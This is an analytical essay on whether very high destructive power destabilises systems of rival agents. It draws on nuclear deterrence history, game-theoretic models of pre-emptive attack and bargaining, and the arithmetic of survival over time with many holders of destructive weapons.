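# Whether very high levels of destructive power destabilise a system of agents

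## The claim and the terms needed to test it

States, armed groups and other actors sometimes have the weapons to do one another enormous harm. Since 1945, scholars and officials have argued about how such power affects the whole system of actors. Some think it must eventually end in catastrophe, because a single attack or accident would be enough. Others think it keeps the peace, because nobody starts a war they expect to destroy them. Most of the evidence comes from nuclear weapons, but the question applies to anything one actor could use to wreck the others, including engineered pathogens and advanced AI.

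A *system of agents* is a set of actors who affect one another and have no ruler above them who can enforce peace. The world's states form such a system because the United Nations cannot compel a great power to obey it. The citizens of a well-policed country do not form one, because the state can enforce peace among them.

The claim that great destructive power destabilises a system of agents has a strong form and a conditional form. In the strong form, enough destructive power destabilises *any* such system, regardless of who the agents are, how many there are or what weapons they hold. In the conditional form, whether it does so depends on further facts, such as whether the agents are cautious and well informed, whether a surprise attack could destroy their weapons before they use them, and whether the holders are two governments or thousands of laboratories. One sound counterexample would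 refute the strong form. The conditional form is harder to refute, but anyone who holds it has to name the facts that matter, and people may be able to change some of them.

The rival claim is that mutual fear stabilises the system. It also has an absolute version, in which highly destructive weapons end great wars by themselves, and a more modest one, in which they do so only if governments build, guard and control them in the right way.

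### Where the argument came from

Alfred Nobel, the inventor of dynamite, predicted in the nineteenth century that civilised nations would recoil from war once two army corps could annihilate each other in a second. No army came near that power before the atomic bomb, so the two world wars hardly tested his prediction, but the bomb made it testable.

On 28 November 1945, less than four months after Hiroshima, the philosopher Bertrand Russell told the House of Lords that he expected the bomb to become far more destructive and far cheaper (Hansard, 1945). He also thought an atomic explosion might one day set off a much larger one by fusing hydrogen, the principle of the hydrogen bomb, which was first tested seven years later. He asked whether a scientific society can continue to exist or must "inevitably bring itself to destruction", and answered that it could survive only by abolishing war.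 He said it was "not enough to make war rare". He thought treaties against the bomb were useless, because a country preparing for war would lose more by obeying them than by breaking them. He wanted an international body, strong enough to fight a great power, to hold all the atomic weapons. Such a body would be a ruler in the sense defined above, so the world's states would no longer be a system of agents. This remedy puts Russell close to the strong form of the claim.

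Viscount Maugham, a former Lord Chancellor, spoke next and made the rival case. He said the only answer to the bomb was reprisal, and that a future Hitler would think very hard before dropping one if he knew a store of bombs was ready for use against him. But this early defence of deterrence depended on who held the bomb and how many holders there were. Maugham did not want every nation to have it, because he expected brutal dictators to appear again, as they had since before the Christian era. He proposed leaving the weapons with a few trustees, or with the United States alone.

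Ten years later, the mathematician John von Neumann (1955) argued in *Can we survive technology?* that the danger came from the finite size of the Earth, not from accidents or human errors. Each industrial advance had extended the area that human operations affected, and the Earth was running out of room. A large country once had the time and territory to recover from a military surprise. With nuclear weapons, even a minor invention might decide a war before the other side could devise a counter to it. Von Neumann saw "little chance of a purely passive equilibrium" between the two superpowers, though he thought it presumptuous to say firmly whether war would come by 1980. The word "passive" leaves room for an equilibrium that people work to maintain. The only safeguard he offered, in a passage reproduced in *John von Neumann on how to safely progress with technology*, was a sequence of "small,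 correct decisions", so his view is nearer to the conditional form of the claim than his gloomy tone suggests.

In June 1955, the Canadian foreign minister Lester Pearson said that "the balance of terror has succeeded the balance of power". He probably coined the phrase "balance of terror". By 1958 the belief behind it was common, and Wohlstetter (1958), in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, listed Winston Churchill, Raymond Aron, Henry Kissinger and George Kennan among those who held it.

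### Absolute and relative power

A balance of power concerns *relative power*, which is an agent's strength compared with its rivals'. What Pearson called a balance of terror depends on *absolute destructive power*, which is the total harm an agent can do, regardless of its rivals' strength.

Suppose that two rivals have ten warheads each, and that each warhead would kill 100,000 people. A war in which both fire everything kills two million. Now both multiply their arsenals by a hundred. Neither has gained on the other, since a thousand against a thousand is the same ratio as ten against ten, but the war could now kill 200 million. (The real toll would rise more slowly, because the later warheads would fall on emptier places.)

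Much reasoning about war depends only on the ratio of power between states. A state attacks when it expects to win and holds back when it does not. On that reasoning, the hundredfold increase should change nothing, because it leaves that ratio the same. The claim at issue is that the increase changes a great deal. This is hard to test against history, because a state that acquires its first nuclear bomb becomes both stronger relative to its neighbours and able to do more harm in total. If its behaviour then changes, either could be the cause.

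### Two senses of stability

Nuclear strategists have mostly used "stability" to mean a low *likelihood of attack*, which is the probability that some agent starts a fight in a given period. In *Keynes Goes Nuclear* (2019), the historian Benjamin Wilson traces this usage to a 1958 paper by the economist Thomas Schelling. Schelling had trained on models of national economies that return to balance after a shock, and he modelled deterrence the same way. He considered deterrence more stable the more alarms, accidents and misinformation it could withstand without an attack.

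The *survival of the system* is a separate matter. It is the probability that the system still exists after a given time. Let *p* be the probability that a war breaks out in any one year, and *q* the probability that a war, once begun, ends the system. If both stay constant and the years are independent, the chance that the system survives *T* years is

(1 − *pq*)^*T*.

With moderately destructive weapons, the annual chance of an attack, *p*, might be 5%, and the chance that an attack destroys the system, *q*, might be 1%. The system then has about a 95% chance of lasting a century. If the agents acquire far more destructive weapons, fear might reduce *p* to 0.5% while *q* rises to 50%. Attacks are then ten times rarer, but the system's chance of lasting a century falls to about 78%.

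These numbers are invented, and others would reverse the result. If fear had cut *p* to 0.05%, the chance of survival would have risen to between 97% and 98%. The result depends on whether fear reduces the frequency of war by a larger factor than the weapons increase its deadliness. Russell and Maugham were partly addressing different questions on this point. Maugham argued that reprisal would make an attack unlikely, and Russell could have agreed while still objecting that making an attack unlikely is not enough. In practice, *p* is also not a single quantity, because safety from nuclear war may make smaller wars between nuclear-armed rivals more likely, a thesis called the stability–instability paradox.

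### Deterrence and what it requires

*Deterrence* means preventing an attack by making the attacker expect to lose more than it would gain. Nuclear Policy 101 (2025) traces the word to criminal lawyers, who used it when discussing punishment. Deterring a state is harder in one respect, because only the victim can punish the attacker and the attack may have disarmed the victim, whereas a robbery does not damage the court that punishes the thief.

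Wohlstetter, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that the US Air Force funded, built his case on this. The journalist Richard Rovere had written that even if the Russians had ten thousand missiles with warheads, and the Americans only ten hydrogen bombs on ten obsolete bombers, a Russian attack would still be folly. Wohlstetter replied that the ten bombs deter only if they arrive. Even with the bombers dispersed and in very strong shelters, he put a bomber's chance of surviving the attack aimed at it at around one in a million. Survival was also just one of six hurdles. A retaliatory force had to

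- operate in peacetime at a bearable cost, without dangerous accidents or false alarms
- survive the attack
- receive the order to retaliate
- reach enemy territory
- get past the air defences
- destroy targets that the enemy might have sheltered or evacuated.

He concluded that deterrence in the 1960s would be "neither inevitable nor impossible".

A force that can clear these hurdles gives its owner a *secure second strike*, the ability to retaliate with great force after absorbing a surprise attack. When both sides have one, the condition is *mutual assured destruction*. In his "Mutual Deterrence" speech, the US defence secretary Robert McNamara (1967) described the American force as 1,000 missile launchers underground, another 656 on 41 submarines, and about 600 long-range bombers. This force kept more than 2,200 weapons on alert. Delivering 400 of them, less than a fifth, on the Soviet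 Union would destroy over a third of its population and half its industry.

An example in Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980) shows what can happen without a secure second strike. A householder with a gun goes downstairs at night and meets a burglar with a gun. The burglar would like to leave, and the householder would like him to go. But each may shoot first because he fears that the other is about to shoot, or that the other fears being shot. Neither has a *predatory motive*, a gain from attacking an opponent who would have stayed peaceful. Both have a *pre-emptive motive*, a gain from attacking an opponent who is expected to attack anyway. The strength of the pre-emptive motive depends on the *first-strike advantage*, which is how much better it is to attack first than to be attacked first. Each man would have much less reason to shoot first if being shot at did not impair his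 ability to shoot back.

In his *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, McNamara advised that nuclear war was unlikely while US retaliatory forces were secure. If it came, he thought it would more probably grow out of a crisis or a limited war than out of a surprise attack in normal times. One possible cause he listed was a Soviet attack prompted by fear of an American one.

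Schelling noted that worry about surprise attack can reverse the usual preference for fewer missiles, and the hundredfold example suggests why. Suppose that each warhead has an even chance of destroying one enemy warhead on the ground. If each side has ten warheads and the attacker fires one at each of the victim's, five will survive on average. If each side has a thousand, five hundred will survive on average. The ratio between the rivals is the same, but the retaliation is a hundred times larger. A rise in absolute power alone can therefore make a deliberate attack less attractive. This counts against the strong form of the claim, at least where it concerns the likelihood of attack. It does not make accidents less likely, since a thousand warheads create more opportunities for them than ten.

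### Misuse and mishandling

*Misuse* is deliberate destructive use. *Mishandling* is release or use through accident, false alarm or loss of control. People can drop a bomb by mistake, or launch one because of a false radar warning, even though, as Maugham told the Lords, nobody can make one by mistake.

Deterrence works on decisions, and Schelling (1960), in *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, argued that it therefore bears on mishandling too: "accidents do not cause war. Decisions cause war." A false alarm leads to war only if it frightens somebody into attacking, and he is less likely to attack if he can safely wait. Schelling's example was a bomber force that keeps some armed aircraft permanently in the air. Such a force may have more crashes but still be less prone to accidental war, because the airborne aircraft would survive a surprise attack. Their government can therefore take a few more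 minutes over an ambiguous warning, and the enemy, knowing this, can be calmer too.

This is a good argument about nuclear false alarms, but it does not apply to all mishandling. A pathogen that escapes from a laboratory can kill without anyone deciding to attack, and threats of retaliation cannot stop it. Deterrence can also fail to prevent misuse if the attacker does not mind dying or expects to remain unidentified. Both problems get worse as more agents hold the means of destruction. This is one worry behind the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", according to which some future technology would make the devastation of civilisation very likely unless governance became far stronger.

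### What each kind of evidence can show

A formal model can refute the strong form of the claim as a matter of logic by describing one system in which agents have unlimited destructive power and nobody attacks, but it cannot show that real governments resemble the agents in the model.

Statistics on states help estimate *p*, the frequency of war, but hardly help estimate *q*, because nuclear-armed states have never fought a nuclear war with each other. Nuclear-armed rivals have also existed only since the first Soviet test in 1949. If the risk of nuclear war between them had been 3% a year, the chance of avoiding one for the 77 years since would have been about one in ten, so a risk that high looks doubtful. At 1% a year, the chance would have been 46%. The absence of nuclear war so far is therefore compatible with a 1% annual risk, which would give the world only a 37% chance of avoiding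 nuclear war for the next hundred years.

Histories of crises can show whether leaders held back out of fear, and how much they did not know at the time. Accident records give some idea of how often mishandling occurs and how many safeguards failed to stop it, but estimating the probability of war from near misses takes a good deal of guesswork. Experiments can raise absolute destructive power while holding relative power fixed, which has never happened in history. However, the players stand to lose only a little money, or nothing if they are language models. The comparison with advanced AI tests how widely any conclusion applies, since nuclear deterrence has relied on weapons that are hard to make and on attackers whom the victim can usually identify.

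## Models of deliberate attack between rational rivals

The householder and the burglar in Schelling's example would both rather part peacefully, yet either may shoot. Economists have since modelled this situation as a game with explicit payoffs, which lets them work out when deadlier weapons make striking first more attractive. Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2008), in *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk*, took up the question because the evidence seemed mixed. Scholars generally agree that nuclear weapons helped to keep American and Soviet forces from fighting each other directly, but also that the spread of semi-automatic weapons fuels civil wars in Africa. A theory in which arms only deter cannot explain both. The version published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2010) reached the same main results.

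### The peace-or-attack game

Two groups face the same choice in every period: stay peaceful or attack. While both stay peaceful, each receives a benefit π and the game goes on. Once either attacks, the game ends, and each side receives a single payoff that sums up everything the war will bring it. That payoff depends on who moved first:

- *F* goes to a side that strikes first at a peaceful opponent
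- *W* goes to each side when both attack at once
- *S* goes to a side that suffers a surprise attack while it is peaceful.

Striking first is better than a simultaneous start, which is better than suffering a surprise, so *F* > *W* > *S*.

A benefit that arrives one period later is worth only δ times as much to the players, where the discount factor δ lies between 0 and 1. If peace yields π per period, lasting peace is worth *V* = π + δπ + δ²π + … = π/(1 − δ). For example, if π is 3 and δ is 0.9, *V* is 30. The predatory motive is then *F* − *V*, and the pre-emptive motive is *W* − *S*.

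Assume first that both sides know *V* exactly, and that each knows the other knows it. Peace can then last if and only if *F* is at most *V* for both of them. The payoff *S* does not affect this condition, because in a lasting peace neither side expects a surprise attack, so each only has to compare *F* with *V*.

With full information of this kind, more weapons always help deter attack. If both arsenals grow equally, war becomes worse for everybody, including the side that starts it, so *F* falls while *V* does not change. This is an algebraic version of the case for deterrence that Maugham made in the Lords.

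But mutual attack is also an equilibrium, however valuable peace is, because a side that is certain it will be attacked gets *W* by attacking and *S* by waiting. Which of the two outcomes rivals reach depends on how they deal with doubt about each other.

### How much fear it takes

Suppose that a government thinks its rival will attack with probability *r*. Staying peaceful then gives it (1 − *r*)*V* + *rS* on average, and attacking gives it (1 − *r*)*F* + *rW*. The two are equal when

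*r* = (*V* − *F*) / [(*V* − *F*) + (*W* − *S*)].

Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, called this threshold the "critical risk", though he used slightly simpler payoffs. Above it, even a government that would much prefer peace does better to strike. Ellsberg wanted American planners to keep the Soviet critical risk high, so that an ambiguous radar signal could not make an attack look sensible to Soviet leaders.

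Ellsberg's example was a proposal to put medium-range missiles in Europe at fixed, unprotected sites. Soviet forces could destroy these missiles on the ground, so the missiles would hardly change what the Soviet Union could expect from striking first. But they would make being struck first much worse for the Soviet Union. In the notation above, *F* barely changes and *S* drops sharply, so the Soviet critical risk falls. The American critical risk also falls, because the missiles would make an American first strike more effective. He argued that planners who looked only at *F* would approve the missiles as an apparent boost to deterrence and make war more likely.

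Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether fear could escalate between two rational players, with each attacking because he thinks the other thinks he will attack, and so on. In the text reprinted in Schelling (1980), joint peace is worth 1 to each player, a successful surprise attack 0.5, suffering one −0.5, and a simultaneous attack 0. Each player also has a known chance of attacking when he should not, through error or irrationality. If that chance is 20% for both, waiting is worth 0.64 and planning an attack on a rival who means to wait is worth 0.4, so both wait. At 80%, waiting is worth 0.04 and attacking 0.1, so both attack. With these payoffs, attacking becomes the better choice when the shared chance exceeds one half.

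Fear does not build up gradually in Schelling's basic model. Either the basic danger is enough to make one player strike, in which case the other strikes too, or it is not enough and both can see that, so reasoning about what the other thinks adds no further danger. To get fears that build on each other by degrees, Schelling had to add something else. One possibility was nervousness, where each man's fright makes him more likely to fire and so frightens the other. Another was an imperfect warning system. A government that requires less evidence before it responds will miss fewer real attacks but react to more false alarms. This puts its rival in more danger, which gives the rival reason to require less evidence too. Both may end up ready to fire on very little evidence, even though each adjusted sensibly to the other and both would gladly have agreed to require more.

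Wilson points out that nuclear war would be all but inevitable if the rivals were in a strict prisoner's dilemma, a game in which attacking is the better choice whatever the other side does. The peace-or-attack game becomes close to that dilemma as soon as *F* exceeds *V*. Much therefore depends on the assumption that lasting peace is worth more than a successful surprise attack, which is as much about what governments want as about what weapons do.

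### When rivals judge the situation slightly differently

Chassang and Padró i Miquel's main step was to drop the assumption that both sides agree perfectly about *V*. In their second version of the game, the benefit of peace varies from period to period, and each side sees it with a small private error. This creates what they call *strategic risk*, the danger that one side may choose peace while the other, having read the situation slightly differently, attacks.

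Even tiny errors in governments' readings of the benefits of peace can matter. A government that gets a very low reading will attack whatever it expects its rival to do. A government with a slightly higher reading also attacks, because it fears that its rival got a very low one. The same reasoning applies to higher and higher readings up to a cutoff, above which governments stay peaceful.

Now take a government whose reading falls exactly on the cutoff. Its rival's reading is as likely to be below its own as above it, so it must put the risk of attack at one half. Better intelligence doesn't help, because all that matters is which of two nearly identical readings is the lower, and that remains a coin toss however close together they are. Peace therefore survives only if it pays a government that sees a 50% risk of attack:

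½*V* + ½*S* > ½*F* + ½*W*, which is the same as *F* + *W* − *S* < *V*.

In Ellsberg's terms, peace requires the critical risk to exceed one half. Under full information, it required only that *F* be no higher than *V*. With a little uncertainty, the pre-emptive motive *W* − *S* is added to *F*, and because this motive is always positive, peace is harder to keep. Chassang and Padro i Miquel show that if *F* + *W* − *S* is above *V*, immediate war is the only equilibrium that survives this uncertainty.

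When both arsenals grow, *F*, *W* and *S* all fall. The fall in *F* favours peace, as before. But if *S* falls faster than *W*, the gap between them widens, and each side has more to lose by waiting. If that gap widens by more than *F* falls, the extra weapons now make peace harder to keep, even though both governments may want war less than they did before.

### An illustration with numbers

When this happens depends on how *F*, *W* and *S* change with the size of the arsenals. Chassang and Padro i Miquel offer a simple version in which two sides fight over a prize. Each side's chance of winning equals its share of all effective weapons, and the damage it suffers depends on the other side's effective weapons. Surprise multiplies the attacker's weapons by a factor above 1 and the victim's by a factor below 1.

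The numbers that follow are an illustration and do not describe any real weapon. Let the prize be 10, and let surprise multiply the attacker's arsenal by 1.5 and the victim's by 0.5. Both sides own the same arsenal *k*. Weapons of effective size *x* do damage *D*(*x*) = 100*x*⁴/(1 + *x*⁴), a curve that starts almost flat, climbs steeply around *x* = 1 and levels off at 100. The payoffs are then

- *F* = 7.5 − *D*(0.5*k*)
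- *W* = 5 − *D*(*k*)
- *S* = 2.5 − *D*(1.5*k*).

The last two columns of the table give the value that lasting peace must have if peace is to hold.

| Arsenal *k* | *W* | *S* | Pre-emptive motive *W* − *S* | Peace needed, full information (*F*) | Peace needed, strategic risk (*F* + *W* − *S*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 10 |
| 0.7 | −14.4 | −52.4 | 38.0 | 6.0 | 44.0 |
| 1 | −45.0 | −81.0 | 36.0 | 1.6 | 37.6 |
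| 2 | −89.1 | −96.3 | 7.2 | −42.5 | −35.3 |
| without limit | −95 | −97.5 | 2.5 | −92.5 | −90 |

Under full information, the requirement falls as *k* rises. Under strategic risk, it more than quadruples to a peak of about 46 near *k* = 0.8, then falls sharply. Two rivals who value lasting peace at 30 would keep the peace with no weapons, fight if their arsenals were between roughly 0.5 and 1.1, and keep the peace again with larger arsenals.

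The hump arises because the damage curve is steep in the middle. At *k* = 0.7, a side that strikes first faces retaliation weakened to an effective size of 0.35, which does damage of about 1.5. If it waits and is struck first, it faces an effective size of 1.05, which does damage of about 55, more than half of everything it could lose. At *k* = 2, even the attacker suffers damage of 50. The victim suffers 99, and would have suffered 94 in a simultaneous war, so rushing to pre-empt reduces its losses very little.

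The two arsenals are equal in every row, so relative power stays the same and only absolute destructive power changes. Its effect depends on the starting level. Increasing both arsenals a hundredfold raises the requirement from 10 to 44 if they start at 0.007, but lowers it from 10 to −35 if they start at 0.02.

Chassang and Padro i Miquel interpret the hump as reflecting the difference between guns and nuclear weapons. They take a larger *k* to mean better weapons as well as more of them, so a society moving from traditional arms to machine guns reaches the steep part of the curve. A weapon is dangerous, on this account, when it hurts the side that moves second far more than the side that moves first.

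### What drives the result

The bottom row of the table is a counterexample to the strong form of the claim. Two rational rivals with no ruler above them can have unlimited arsenals without either having a reason to attack, so peace lasts and the system survives. How far this result applies to real governments depends on the model's assumptions, some of which can be tested by changing them.

The model assumes that damage has a ceiling. Chassang and Padro i Miquel defend this assumption on the ground that the exact number of bombs makes no difference in a complete nuclear holocaust. That seems right for a single country, which its enemies can destroy only once. But the result depends on the ceiling. If damage instead grew with the square of the arsenal and never levelled off, so that *D*(*x*) = *x*², the requirement in the example would be 10 + *k*², and every additional weapon would make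 peace harder. The damage from real weapons does level off eventually, but it may follow that curve over a wide range of arsenal sizes, and within that range more weapons would still make peace harder.

Deterrence also depends on how much of the victim's arsenal would survive a surprise attack. In the example, half of its strength always survives. If the attack destroyed the entire arsenal, the attacker would take the prize of 10 undamaged however many weapons the victim had owned, and the requirement would never fall below 15. This is Wohlstetter's objection to Rovere again, that only the weapons that would reach the attacker deter an attack. With a smaller first-strike advantage, in which surprise multiplied the attacker's weapons by only 1.1 and the victim's by 0.9, the hump would disappear and the requirement would fall steadily from 6 as the arsenals grew. So the dangerous middle range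 comes from the advantage of surprise where the damage curve is steep, and governments have some control over that advantage through how they base and protect their forces.

Schelling called a weapon that can hurt only people, and cannot damage the other side's striking force, "profoundly defensive", because it gives its owner no reason to strike first. In the game's notation, it lowers *F* for the enemy without giving its owner a better first strike. He wrote that, by the same logic, one should welcome discoveries that make retaliatory weapons deadlier to populations. He compared the arrangement to the old practice of exchanging hostages, with each side holding the other's whole population.

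The pre-emptive motive stops mattering when arsenals are huge only if it is also small at that level. Chassang and Padro i Miquel assume that it is lowest there, which is weaker than assuming that it reaches zero. In the example, a gap of 2.5 remains because the side that moves first still has a better chance of winning the prize. That gap is tiny next to damage of nearly 100, though it would matter to a leader who cared about prevailing and not about the damage.

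The game also leaves out accidental launches and irrational players. It assumes that arsenals are equal and fixed from the start, whereas real rivals have to build theirs and so pass through the dangerous middle of the curve, perhaps at different speeds. Rivals who disarm from 2 to 0.7 would also re-enter that range. This is an argument against stopping halfway, but if peace is worth more than 10, the example gives no reason to prefer the largest arsenals to none.

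The result shows whether peace can hold, but it does not give an annual probability of war. Chassang and Padro i Miquel solve the game in the limit where the uncertainty vanishes. If any uncertainty remains, each period carries some chance that both sides' readings of the situation fall below the cutoff. Very large arsenals lower the cutoff, which makes an attack less likely, but they also reduce each side's payoff from a war from 5 to −95. In the earlier formula, *p* falls and *q* rises, and the game does not determine which changes more.

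### Unequal arsenals

Under full information inequality is bad for peace, because the stronger side's *F* rises. Under strategic risk it can help. The general condition for two unequal sides, labelled 1 and 2, is that *V* exceeds both *F*₁ and *F*₂ and that

(*V* − *F*₁)(*V* − *F*₂) > (*W*₁ − *S*₁)(*W*₂ − *S*₂).

The right-hand side multiplies the two pre-emptive motives because each side's fear makes the other's more serious. If one side becomes overwhelmingly strong, the weaker side loses nearly everything in a war whether or not it attacks first, so it has almost nothing to gain from pre-emption. The stronger side knows this and has little reason to fear a surprise attack. The product therefore shrinks towards zero, leaving only the stronger side's predatory motive.

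In the illustration, peace between two sides with arsenals of 0.7 holds only if it is worth at least 44. If one side keeps 0.7 while the other's arsenal grows without limit, peace needs to be worth only about 8.5. Chassang and Padro i Miquel conclude that policies meant to level the field between hostile groups may be misguided. They do not recommend a monopoly of force, because the weaker side has to keep enough weapons to make predation unattractive. The more it keeps, the better. If it held an arsenal of 2, peace would hold down to a value of −40.

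The model gives a similar reversal for peacekeeping. Under full information, promising outside troops who arrive late makes war more likely, because it shortens the punishment that deters the attacker. Under strategic risk, the same promise can make war less likely, because it also limits what the victim of a surprise attack stands to lose. It helps most in wars where the victim's position would otherwise keep getting worse. Reducing the losses from war can therefore make war less likely.

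### When the prospect of war wins concessions

The governments in this game can attack or leave each other alone, but they cannot make demands. Baliga and Sjöström (2019), in *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, studied rivals who can make demands. Two players each hold part of a disputed territory. Each decides whether to challenge the other by sending forces to occupy more of it, a move that cannot be taken back. Only the player making a challenge knows what it costs them in money, reputation or trouble at home. If just one player challenges, the other can give way or fight. If both challenge, they fight. The winner of a fight takes all the territory, and each side bears a cost of conflict φ whether it wins or loses.

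φ isolates absolute destructive power better than the arsenal *k* does, because raising φ does not change anyone's chance of winning. A separate quantity, θ, measures how much moving first raises that chance.

For two equal players, with the value of holding the whole territory set at 1, a higher cost of conflict makes conflict more likely if φ + θ is below ½ and less likely if it is above ½. The higher this cost, the more land a player will give up to avoid war, which makes challenging him more tempting. Once he would already surrender everything, a further rise in the cost gives a challenger nothing more to extort and only makes challenging more dangerous, because both players might challenge at once.

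In one numerical example from the paper, with no first-mover advantage, the cost of conflict is 0.5, which is the turning point. Each side challenges with a probability of 20%, so both challenge, and war follows, 4% of the time. The same formulas give about a 2% chance of war when the cost is either 0.25 or 1. Doubling the cost from 0.5 to 1 therefore roughly halves the chance of war and leaves the expected damage about the same.

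In both models, the danger of conflict rises with destructiveness, peaks at intermediate levels, and then falls. In the peace-or-attack game, rivals in the middle range fight because each fears the other, whereas in this one they fight because each counts on the other's fear. Baliga and Sjöström suggest that the initial rise may explain why the Cold War brought so many provocations and proxy wars, and they connect it with the stability–instability paradox.

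When fear drives aggression, reassurance works and looking tough makes things worse. When a lack of fear drives it, as in a game of chicken, looking weak invites a challenge. Baliga and Sjöström find that rivals are in the second situation when conflict would do them great harm. But their model assumes that a player who makes no challenge never risks war, because he can always give way. If players had to fear surprise attacks that led straight to war, the prospect of great harm and a large first-mover advantage could put them back in the first situation. The result for very harmful conflicts therefore depends, much as Chassang and Padró i Miquel's does, on surprise attacks not being worthwhile.

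In the paper's two-period version of the model, a player who loses land in the first period has more reason to challenge in the second. In an example with equal starting shares, neither side challenges in the first period. Rivals who expect to remain neighbours are more careful than the one-period game suggests, although a strong player who starts with very little land may still challenge immediately.

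### Decisive fighting and the breakdown of anarchy

These games model the likelihood of attack, while other work examines whether the system survives. Hirshleifer (1995), in *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, defined anarchy as a system whose members can seize and defend resources without regulation from above, which makes it a system of agents in the sense used here. Each member divides its effort between producing things and fighting over them. Hirshleifer argued that anarchy is a fragile kind of spontaneous order that lasts only if extra fighting effort brings strongly diminishing returns and everybody's income stays above the minimum needed to survive. Otherwise it gives way to a hierarchy, or to what he called "amorphy", a formless condition in which nobody holds resources long enough to defend them.

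At first sight this supports the claim that great destructive power destabilises. Hirshleifer's crucial quantity, though, is the *decisiveness* of fighting, and decisiveness is about relative power. Skaperdas (2005), in *Anarchy*, gives the formula that economists most often use. If two sides have arms *A* and *B*, the first wins with probability

*A*^*d* / (*A*^*d* + *B*^*d*),

where *d* is the decisiveness. A side with twice its rival's arms wins 67% of the time if *d* is 1, and 97% of the time if *d* is 5. Multiply both arsenals by a hundred and neither figure changes, because the formula depends only on the ratio of *A* to *B*. A war fought with clubs could be highly decisive, and a nuclear war between two well-protected forces might not be decisive at all.

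Hirshleifer treated each contestant as a single actor. Hausken (2006), in *The Stability of Anarchy and Breakdown of Production*, allowed for the collective action problem inside groups, where each member would rather leave the fighting to the others. Contrary to Hirshleifer, he found that the mixture of fighting and production is stable even when fighting is very decisive and incomes have to meet a strict minimum. In his model, greater decisiveness still makes the balance gradually easier to upset and reduces the number of groups that can coexist, whereas a higher cost of fighting increases that number. The abrupt collapse that Hirshleifer described therefore seems to depend on treating whole societies as single actors.

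Neither result settles the question about absolute power. A new weapon may well change both decisiveness and destructiveness, and not always in the same direction. Von Neumann's worry that a minor invention might decide a war concerned decisiveness. Once both sides can retaliate after any attack, a lead in warheads gives much less advantage, although a war would do far more harm. Absolute power could also matter through Hirshleifer's other condition, since a sufficiently destructive war would push the survivors' incomes below the minimum.

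Skaperdas treats the destruction that war causes as a separate factor, and in his model it favours a settlement. Suppose two equally strong countries have 100 units of output between them. If war would destroy 50 units, each country can expect 25 from fighting and 50 from an even split. If war would destroy 99 units, each can expect half a unit from fighting, so both would prefer almost any division. The more a war would destroy, the wider the range of bargains that both sides prefer to it. But the two sides must be able to communicate to reach a settlement, and war can remain an equilibrium when they hold different private beliefs about their situation.

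## Models of error, malice and many holders of destructive power

The rivals in these models attack only when attacking looks better than waiting, so the models leave out accidents and people who want to kill as many others as possible. The best argument that great destructive power destabilises a system of agents relies on such cases. According to this argument, deterrence makes disaster rare but never impossible, a small risk repeated every year eventually leads to disaster, and one disaster is enough to end the system once weapons are destructive enough.

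### Survival as a product of yearly chances

Treating one disaster as enough means setting *q* in the earlier formula to 1. Let *p*ₜ be the chance that the disaster happens in year *t* if it has not happened before. To last *n* years the system has to get through each year in turn, so its chance of survival is

(1 − *p*₁) × (1 − *p*₂) × … × (1 − *p*ₙ).

If the chance of disaster is the same *p* every year, the system's chance of surviving *n* years is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For any *p* above zero, this falls towards zero as *n* grows. At 1% a year the system has an even chance of lasting 69 years, and at 0.1% it has an even chance of lasting 693. Deterrence that makes disaster ten times rarer makes the system last about ten times as long, but disaster is still almost certain eventually.

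The conclusion depends on the yearly chance not falling too quickly. Suppose it starts at 1% and falls smoothly, halving every decade. The yearly chances then add up to about 0.15 over all future years, and the system has an 86% chance of surviving for ever. If the yearly chance halves every fifty years instead, the chance of surviving for ever is 48%. In general, the system has some chance of surviving for ever if the yearly chances add up to a finite total and none of them is 100%.

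A yearly risk can also fall too slowly to prevent the system from eventually ending. If it is 1% in the first year, half a percent in the second, a third of a percent in the third and so on, the total grows without limit and the system is certain to end. Yet it would have about an 87% chance of lasting a million years, so "almost certain in the end" can be true but of little practical interest. The argument would be worrying if the yearly risk had a floor, high enough to matter within centuries, that no improvement in weapons, institutions or warning systems could lower, but the arithmetic can't establish that such a floor exists.

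It is also unsafe to compound an average estimate of the yearly risk over many years. Suppose the true yearly risk is either zero or 2%, and both seem equally likely. The average is 1%, and a constant yearly risk of 1% would give the system a 37% chance of lasting a century. The correct figure is 57%, because the system is certain to survive if the risk is zero. Over much longer periods, the chance of survival falls towards 50%.

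### How the number of holders changes the sum

Nine states have nuclear weapons. Suppose, for illustration, that each has a 0.1% chance of using one in any given year, whatever the others do. The chance that nobody uses one for a century is 0.999^900 (nine states over 100 years), or about 41%, so the chance of at least one use is about 59%. The table repeats the calculation for other numbers of holders.

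| Holders | Yearly chance of use by each | Chance of any use in a year | Chance of any use in a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 9.5% |
| 9 | 0.1% | 0.9% | 59% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 9.5% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 63% | almost 100% |

Each of the million holders in the bottom row is a thousand times less likely to use the weapon in a given year than each of the nine states, but at least one of them will probably use it in the first year. Their combined risk would match that of the nine states only if each holder's yearly chance of using it were about nine in a billion.

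These are chances of use, and a use need not end the system, as the two atomic bombings of 1945 showed. If one use in ten were fatal to the system, the nine holders would have about a 9% chance of ending it within a century. More destructive weapons raise the share of uses that are fatal, and more holders raise the number of uses, so the risk is highest when both increase.

The calculation also assumes that the holders are independent, though the years need not be, since each *p*ₜ is already conditional on the past. If the nine governments always reacted to the same crises, and so only ever used their weapons in the same years, the chance of any use in a century would drop from 59% to 9.5%. The combined yearly chance can never exceed the sum of the nine separate chances, 0.9%, and independence gives almost exactly that. So for a few reliable holders, independence is close to the most pessimistic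 assumption about whether a weapon is ever used. It is less pessimistic about the consequences, because nine uses in one crisis are more likely to be fatal than nine uses spread over centuries.

Believers in deterrence have a better objection, that adding a holder changes how the others behave. The United States used nuclear weapons when no other country had them, and has not used them since. A second holder may well have made the first more careful. But for the total risk to stay level, each holder's chance of use has to fall by a factor of 4.5 as the number of holders rises from two to nine, and by a factor of 500,000 as it rises from two to a million. Fear of retaliation might achieve the smaller reduction among governments, but it is hard to see how it could achieve the larger one among private individuals, some of whom expect to stay anonymous or do not mind dying.

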